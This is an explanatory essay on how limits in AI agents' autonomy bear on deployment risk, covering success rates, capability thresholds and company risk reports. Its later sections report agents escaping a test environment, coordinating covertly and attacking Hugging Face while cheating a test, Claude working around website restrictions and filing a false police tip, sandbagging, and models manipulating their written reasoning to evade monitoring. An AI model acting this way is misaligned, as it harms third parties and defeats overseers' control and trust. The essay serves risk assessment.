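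Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But the newsletter The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 40 out of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were unclear, the chart would show 67% success, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 80%.

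The second study, on 18 November, used a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows come from drawing a curve like METR's through the middle of each band, on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
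|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon in October is about one-eighteenth of a working week, but it grew quickly, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the success rate fell more slowly with task length in October than in March. These estimates are rough because each curve runs through only two points. The 80% figures also lie far below the shortest tasks in either band, so their slow growth may come partly from the extrapolation.

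The results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Both are engineering, so the difference between engineering and research doesn't fully explain which tasks agents can do alone.

The agents still did very little high-level planning, so a person had already chosen and defined almost all the tasks that the success rates cover. The rates don't measure how well an agent would do if it had to choose the next task itself.

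### Why OpenAI's figures are so much lower

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's figures discredit the popular forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons people infer for the same models from METR's chart. The inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimates that the real horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

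Using the 80% point makes the contrast look especially large. METR's tasks have well-specified goals and reliable tests, which remove many causes of failure. At a company, a fifth of tasks might fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, such as an instruction that left out an important fact or an experiment that couldn't have worked. If 20% of tasks were impossible for anyone, even a perfect agent couldn't exceed 80% success, and its 80% horizon wouldn't measure its skill. In an addendum, Naam responds to this objection and to the suggestion that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies.

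Part of the gap also comes from how human task times are measured. METR times people who are as new to the project as a new contractor, and warns that its times are probably longer than a professional would need in their daily work. A task that takes a newcomer a week might take a researcher on the project two days. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the same task would count as much shorter at OpenAI than at METR.

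These differences probably don't explain everything. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test did. An agent's program can pass every automatic test and still be unusable because nobody else can maintain it. OpenAI's researchers would have to correct such work.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can give an agent without supervision. OpenAI's figures are weaker support for his claim that progress on real work is slow, because unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and on longer tasks it rose by a factor of 2.7.

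### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI's rates depend on both how good the agents are and which tasks its researchers give them. METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers at a company change what they ask for as they learn what agents can do, which can raise or lower the rate.

Suppose agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones. If 90 of every 100 tasks are routine, the overall completion rate is 75%. Six months later, the agents complete 85% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, and researchers trust them enough to make half of the tasks hard. A chart of the overall rate would show a drop to 62.5%, even though the agents improved at both kinds of task.

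The overall success rate can also rise without agents improving at any kind of work. Monitoring and troubleshooting grew as a share of agents' work at OpenAI during 2026. A company's agents might do only two kinds of work, with the success rates above of 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from none of their work to 39% of it, the overall rate would rise from 25% to 46%, even if the agents got no better at either kind. The rate may also rise because researchers learn to write clearer instructions or stop giving agents the tasks they usually fail.

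Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and the lengths are estimates. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex work and succeeding at it more often. If that continued into October, the doubling from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement. OpenAI could check this by giving October's agents a sample of the March tasks with the original instructions.

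Interventions also limit how much work one person can hand over to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *TechRadar* that OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once and that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them. If each agent needs help every two hours, and each problem takes the researcher 15 minutes to understand and fix, one researcher working on nothing else can keep at most eight agents going. If the agents needed help only every eight hours, the limit would be 32. Longer unaided runs could increase a team's output even if the agents' work became no better.

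The unaided rates also fall quickly as projects get longer. If a project has ten consecutive steps, each with a 46% chance of succeeding without help, only about one project in 2,400 would need no help. With a 79% chance per step, it would be about one in eleven. An agent that notices its failures and tries again can do much better, which is why the failure to backtrack in the shadow evaluations matters so much for long projects.

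### Long runs that need little judgement

Agents can already work alone for a long time when the task gives them clear signals. In *Open-world evaluations* (Kapoor et al., 2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person stepped in only once, which the researchers thought was avoidable.

This differs from scoring well on a benchmark because the agent had to deal with accounts, forms and a review process that its testers didn't control and nobody had adapted to be fair to an AI. But the goal was fixed from the start, and the feedback was clear. A program that doesn't compile produces an error, and Apple either accepts an app or doesn't. The agent never had to decide whether the app was worth building, or whether a disappointing result meant the whole approach was wrong.

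The persona agent ran for longer and had a harder goal, but it had no comparable signal. It was more autonomous by running time, though the two agents had similar numbers of interventions. Only one of the tasks required the agent to change its plan, a difference that neither measure captures.

Time horizons and running times also don't measure learning. The models in Epoch AI's board-game test had all the time they needed and their own notes from 30 games, yet they played no better, so lack of time wasn't what held them back.

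The need to learn during a project may limit how far a trend in time horizons can be extended. Someone who works on a problem for ten weeks spends the first few learning about it and does the rest of the work with skills they didn't have at the start. A model may be able to replace some of that learning with knowledge from its training, but in a new research area, where there is little to know in advance, it would have to learn during the project. If keeping notes doesn't help it learn, its success rate could fall faster on very long tasks than a curve based on shorter ones predicts.

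The models in the board-game test may have written poor notes because nothing in their training rewarded good ones. Developers could train models to write better notes by scoring them on their tenth attempt at a task instead of their first. No evidence yet shows whether such training would carry over to research, where ten attempts at the same kind of problem might take a year.

### What a test of full autonomy would need

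A test of full autonomy would have to let the agent choose its own research question, because that choice is part of the work and OpenAI's agents almost never make it. The organisers would give the agent a field, a budget and three months, and ask it for the most useful research it could do.

The organisers would also have to decide in advance what people may do. Replacing a broken machine seems harmless, but telling the agent that a run has failed is a contribution if the agent hadn't detected the failure. The organisers would therefore log every contact, including who started it, what the person said and whether the agent had already detected the problem. An agent that asks for help at the right moment is more useful than one that carries on in the wrong direction, so the organisers should count the two cases separately. The agent also needs permission to report that it has found nothing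 worth publishing, which the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't have.

A test of how well agents work alone for three months should also include experienced researchers working under the same conditions, with the same budget and no supervisor or colleagues to consult. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a poor result reflects the limits of AI or the difficulty of working alone. Many of the researchers would do badly, because people rarely work alone for that long and a researcher who never hears criticism can get as stuck as an agent.

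To test learning, the organisers could give the agent several projects in the same field and run the last one twice, once with the notes and programs from the earlier projects and once with an empty folder. If the agent did clearly better with the notes and programs, it would have learned something useful. A developer that updates a model's weights between projects could test the updates in the same way.

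The number of projects limits what such a test can prove. An agent that needs help in 26% of its projects still has a 5% chance of completing ten in a row without it. Ruling out a rate as low as 5% with the same confidence would take 59 projects in a row without help, which at three months each is nearly 15 years of agent time. The agents could run in parallel, but experts would have to read all 59 results and keep the log complete, even though nobody is supposed to watch closely enough to interfere.

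## What the limits mean for deployment risk

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe to use long before anyone could run a test like that. One way is to make an inability argument, which means arguing that the model is safe enough because it can't do what the harm would require. For example, if an agent can't carry a research project through alone, it presumably can't set off runaway self-improvement either.

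Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them. Anthropic accepts that the case for such a system's safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, limits on what the system can access, and evidence that the system isn't inclined to deceive people.

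### The inability argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. The harm requires ability X.
2. Tests show that the model lacks X.
3. Deploying the model is therefore acceptable.

A model's lack of an ability doesn't rule out a harm if someone else can supply that ability. For example, a model without research judgement can still speed up research when its users have judgement. A company can also make up for a missing ability by running a thousand cheap attempts and keeping the best. To rule out the harm, the developer has to show that every way of causing it requires the model itself to have the missing ability, which is much harder than showing this for the most obvious way.

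The claim that the model lacks X depends on tests, and a model that has X can still fail them. Its scaffold may be poor, its budget may be too small, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has X. Let $m$ be the chance that a model with X fails the test anyway, and $f$ the chance that a model without X fails it. After a failure, the probability that the model has X is

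$$P(X \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the developer starts with $p = 20\%$, and the test has $m = 30\%$ and $f = 95\%$. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 7%. If the test is so badly designed that 80% of capable models would fail it, the probability drops to just 17%. Whether 7% is low enough depends on the harm. It may be fine if the worst outcome is a wasted research budget, but few people would accept it if the worst outcome were a catastrophe.

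Even if both premises are true, they support the conclusion for only one harm, and only while the model lacks the ability that harm requires. Someone may build a better scaffold that supplies this ability a month after release, or the model may cause a different harm that requires a different ability.

### How three companies define the danger point

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. It therefore defines the ability that, in an inability argument, the company says its model lacks. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of September 2025.

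| Company | Threshold based on replacing researchers | Threshold based on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | "Double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automation |
| OpenAI | High: as much help as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent | Critical: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
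| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has an alert slightly before the level for either acceleration or automation. Crossing an alert triggers an internal assessment and response, but Google doesn't strictly have to announce it.

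Most of the replacement thresholds depend on autonomy and creativity. A company's researchers choose questions and abandon bad ideas, so a model that can't do these things can't replace all of them. If the sceptics are right about agents, these thresholds are still some way off. OpenAI's "high" level is the exception because it describes an engineer who assists a researcher, and the researcher can still choose the question.

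The speed thresholds are different because a company could reach them while people still make every important decision. OpenAI's threshold is a new generation in a fifth of the time, which means five times the earlier pace, while Anthropic's is twice the earlier pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 would put a company almost at Anthropic's threshold and less than halfway to OpenAI's.

Anthropic compares the current pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. To illustrate a doubling of the pace, it uses the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so their product, effective compute, grows ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. At $r$ times the pace, it grows by a factor of $9^r$, so METR's estimate of 1.9 corresponds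 to about 65-fold growth, and the ends of its interval, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to 27-fold and 470-fold growth. The data are too uncertain to show whether growth has reached 81-fold.

Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, because progress also depends on training compute, which AI doesn't speed up. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times to allow for easy ideas running out, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

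Kwa used Anthropic's code to estimate an uplift of about 2.5, which is far below ten. The newest models may help much more, since the estimate covered an earlier quarter, or something other than AI labour may explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, but according to Brinsa, METR treated this as very loose evidence. If Cotra is roughly right, researchers could be working several times faster before the company crosses its speed threshold, so crossing it would be a late warning.

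In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level, the ability to fully automate entry-level research, provided an earlier warning. Under the July 2026 policy, one condition is instead that models could replace all the company's researchers. A model that could do every junior researcher's job would not meet that condition, though it might meet the policy's condition on speed. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

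Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that they should honour it anyway, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the crossing doesn't count. This is a fair worry, although the new wording on speed is more specific than the old, which makes a crossing harder to explain away.

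Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It also plans to improve its security and its tests of Claude's behaviour, and to publish the findings with outside review. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to those recommendations if others don't, because less careful competitors might then set the pace of AI development.

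### The February report

Anthropic first applied the new version of its policy in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which mainly concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low", using an inability argument. It argued that the model was far from able to automate all the work needed in key fields.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the evidence inadequate. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

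The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. A 40% chance in each of four three-month periods would mean an 87% chance within a year.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with employees whose answers implied low risk, so nobody would have found out if some of them had misread the question too. In the first version of its review, METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, since one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up.

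The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the stricter safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR already had little confidence in such surveys because developers in its own 2025 trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed.

METR also had a more basic objection, which was that the harm may not require full automation. AI systems might take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the direction, and progress could then accelerate enormously. Even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would have missed this. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

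METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Months of public use are reasonable evidence about a released model, but a company doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model that only employees use.

### The August report

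The next report came out on 14 August and covered Anthropic's models up to 15 July, including one that wasn't available to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that this internal model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

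Model 2's lead looks large on one of the two available measures and small on the other. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was just 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic trained Model 2 for internal work without working on other skills. If so, a general index would understate how much the model could speed up research.

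Anthropic now had to address speed as well as replacement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. The public report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but Brinsa notes that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

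In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both can be true because models should cross that threshold before the risk becomes high. The disagreement matters because the threshold determines when the company should have stronger safeguards ready.

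Anthropic's position has also shifted since its August report. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks it already has. The policy only requires that automation be a plausible main cause of a doubling in the pace of progress, and METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration would satisfy that. It is still unclear whether the pace has doubled.

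METR also gained more control over what it could publish. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the power to veto publication but didn't use it. In November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information.

### Faster AI research

Faster research can cause harm even if every new model behaves well, because it leaves less time to test models and prepare for them. Suppose outside evaluators need three months to assess a new generation of models. If the gap between generations shrinks from six months to three, the evaluators finish just as the next generation appears, instead of three months before. In its February report, Anthropic also warned that rapid progress under human control could upset the balance of power within and between countries.

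Agents can speed up research without choosing the research questions. Their lack of creativity may prevent the acceleration from becoming self-reinforcing, which would rule out the most extreme outcomes. But even if a company's pace only doubles and then levels off, the time available for oversight is halved.

The same agents can also speed up safety research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He considers the need to build defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he also wants companies to slow down until they have shared safety standards. Agents help most where results are easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model has hidden dangerous goals. Capabilities could therefore advance faster than the safety work meant to keep up with them.

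### Misuse by people

A person who misuses a model supplies the goal and much of the judgement. The ability the model needs depends on the kind of misuse. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical education. To meet its threshold for new ones, a model would have to substitute for world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The argument that a model poses little risk because it lacks expertise is therefore more convincing for new weapons than for known ones.

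Safeguards can also fail regardless of what a model can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon filters were off for eleven months in Claude's exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. Opus 4.8 tends to settle on a research direction too early, but that limitation would not have made up for the missing filters.

Cybersecurity shows that a model can acquire a dangerous skill before it acquires research judgement. OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and tightened its internal security. According to Kahn, the model's final rating was also "critical", which OpenAI had never before given a model for cybersecurity. At that point, OpenAI's automated researcher was still a goal for March 2028. This order makes sense because an attempt to break into a computer system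 either works or doesn't, so a model can practise with clear feedback. An inability argument based on agents' weakness at open-ended research would not have covered this danger.

### Unintended actions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated without payment from OpenAI. According to Cotra, one of the investigators, quoted in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on their test and had worked out a general method of getting the answers.

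Agents that would fail a shadow evaluation could take part in this because the test gave them a fixed goal, so they didn't have to decide what was worth doing, and they could tell quickly whether an attempt had worked. Agents have been most inventive under these conditions.

The attack is also evidence that agents' limits aren't simple. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. This looks more like a coordinated research project than anything in the shadow evaluations. No single agent needed a good plan for the whole project, because hundreds of them could try things and share the results. Tests of a single agent can't detect this kind of ability.

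Kahn reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

Anthropic described less dramatic cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

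In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A program can submit a false tip through a web form without any creativity. Better judgement would have made the mistake less likely, so a limit of the model contributed to the harm.

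Such actions can also be too rare for an ordinary test to find. Mowshowitz points to an earlier Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed the incidents only during a review prompted by the events at OpenAI. At a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would have about a 0.2% chance of finding one. A test would need about 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

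### Unsound results that people trust

Agents can also do harm by producing wrong results that people rely on. In the shadow evaluations, one agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal could work. A safety researcher might ask a similar agent whether anyone can bypass a new safeguard. If the agent tries a few times, fails, and reports that the safeguard is secure, the company may release a model that isn't safe.

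This risk is greatest when agents write well but reason badly. Nobody uses an obviously broken report from a crude agent, but the same mistake is harder to notice when a better agent produces a tidy paper with working code. The usual argument that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities doesn't address this risk, because the harm comes from the agent's inability to reason well.

More output also makes checking harder. Suppose a team receives 100 results a month, of which 10 are wrong, and its checks catch 8. If agents raise the number of results to 800 and the team can still check only 100, it will catch about 8 of the 80 wrong results and miss 72. Even if the agents halve their error rate, the team will miss about 36, compared with 2 before. The team could use other agents to check results, but AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations recommended accepting papers that the experts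 rejected.

In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may do much of the research behind assessments of their own safety, and calls for very high standards of evidence in case the systems have manipulated that evidence. But honest errors can also mislead people. Anthropic's February report counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible cause of harm. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's threat model for misaligned systems explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. It is sensible to separate errors from bad intentions when looking for causes, but a company that assesses only intentions will miss harm from errors.

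### How much safety the limits buy

The limits provide some protection. People still choose the direction of research and decide what to release, and each correction an agent needs gives a person a chance to notice something wrong. In its February report, Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't do complex technical work reliably and people reviewed everything closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight.

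These limits protect most against harms that require a long, secret plan. To keep itself running inside a company without permission, an agent would have to stay hidden for weeks, recover from setbacks, and judge its progress without a score. Agents have done badly at the last two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also concluded that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

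This protection may not last long. After the Hugging Face attack, Cotra expected that frontier agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden deployment within six months, according to Moody. That is one person's forecast, but the trend in unaided work is consistent with it. Companies are also trying hard to remove the limits, because agents that need less help are more useful.

As agents need help less often, people spend less time looking at their work. A researcher who helps each agent for 15 minutes every two hours is looking at its work 12.5% of the time. If the agents improve and need help only every eight hours, that share falls by three-quarters, to about 3%, even though nobody has decided to reduce oversight.

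Corrections also tend to miss agents that succeed by unacceptable means, because researchers step in when an agent is stuck or its results look bad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't stuck, and an agent that cheats successfully has no reason to ask for help. An agent's missing abilities therefore protect people less from this kind of success than from failure.

Companies can look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. But Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write, and that some can complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this record is "progressively diminishing". If monitoring gets worse while agents need less help, the company loses both of its ways of noticing a problem.

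The limits give companies reason to think that a secret, long-running plot is unlikely for now, but much less reason to think that a model is safe to use with broad access and little supervision.

### What an assessment should measure

Outside evaluators already look at more than a model's test scores. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) examined the model's results on 212 benchmarks, reviewed Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire about capabilities and controls, and interviewed a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests, including one in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.

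To assess faster research, evaluators need to track the pace of progress directly. METR recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs to AI research. Evaluators should include internal models from the day most employees can use them, since those models can speed up research before the public knows they exist. To assess misuse, evaluators should compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, because a model's score when working alone doesn't measure what its user contributes.

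For unintended actions, a company should report what its agents can access, how many of their runs a person or a monitor examines, and how long it takes to detect a violation. It could test detection by planting harmless violations in its logs and recording how many its staff find. Since serious unintended actions may occur only once in tens of thousands of runs, evaluators need records of ordinary use as well as tests. They should also cover small models, old models, and large groups of agents working at once.

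To estimate how many unsound results it has accepted, the company could have people repeat a random sample of its accepted findings. If they repeat 50 of 1,000 findings and five turn out to be wrong, about 100 of the 1,000 are probably wrong, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. The sample must come from accepted findings because errors already caught can't mislead anyone.

An assessment also needs an expiry date. METR published its November review 113 days after the date that Anthropic's August report covered. On METR's tests, the length of task that models can complete doubles in slightly less time. A company could commit to making its case again after a fixed number of weeks, or sooner if agents' unaided success rate or access to sensitive systems rises by a stated amount.
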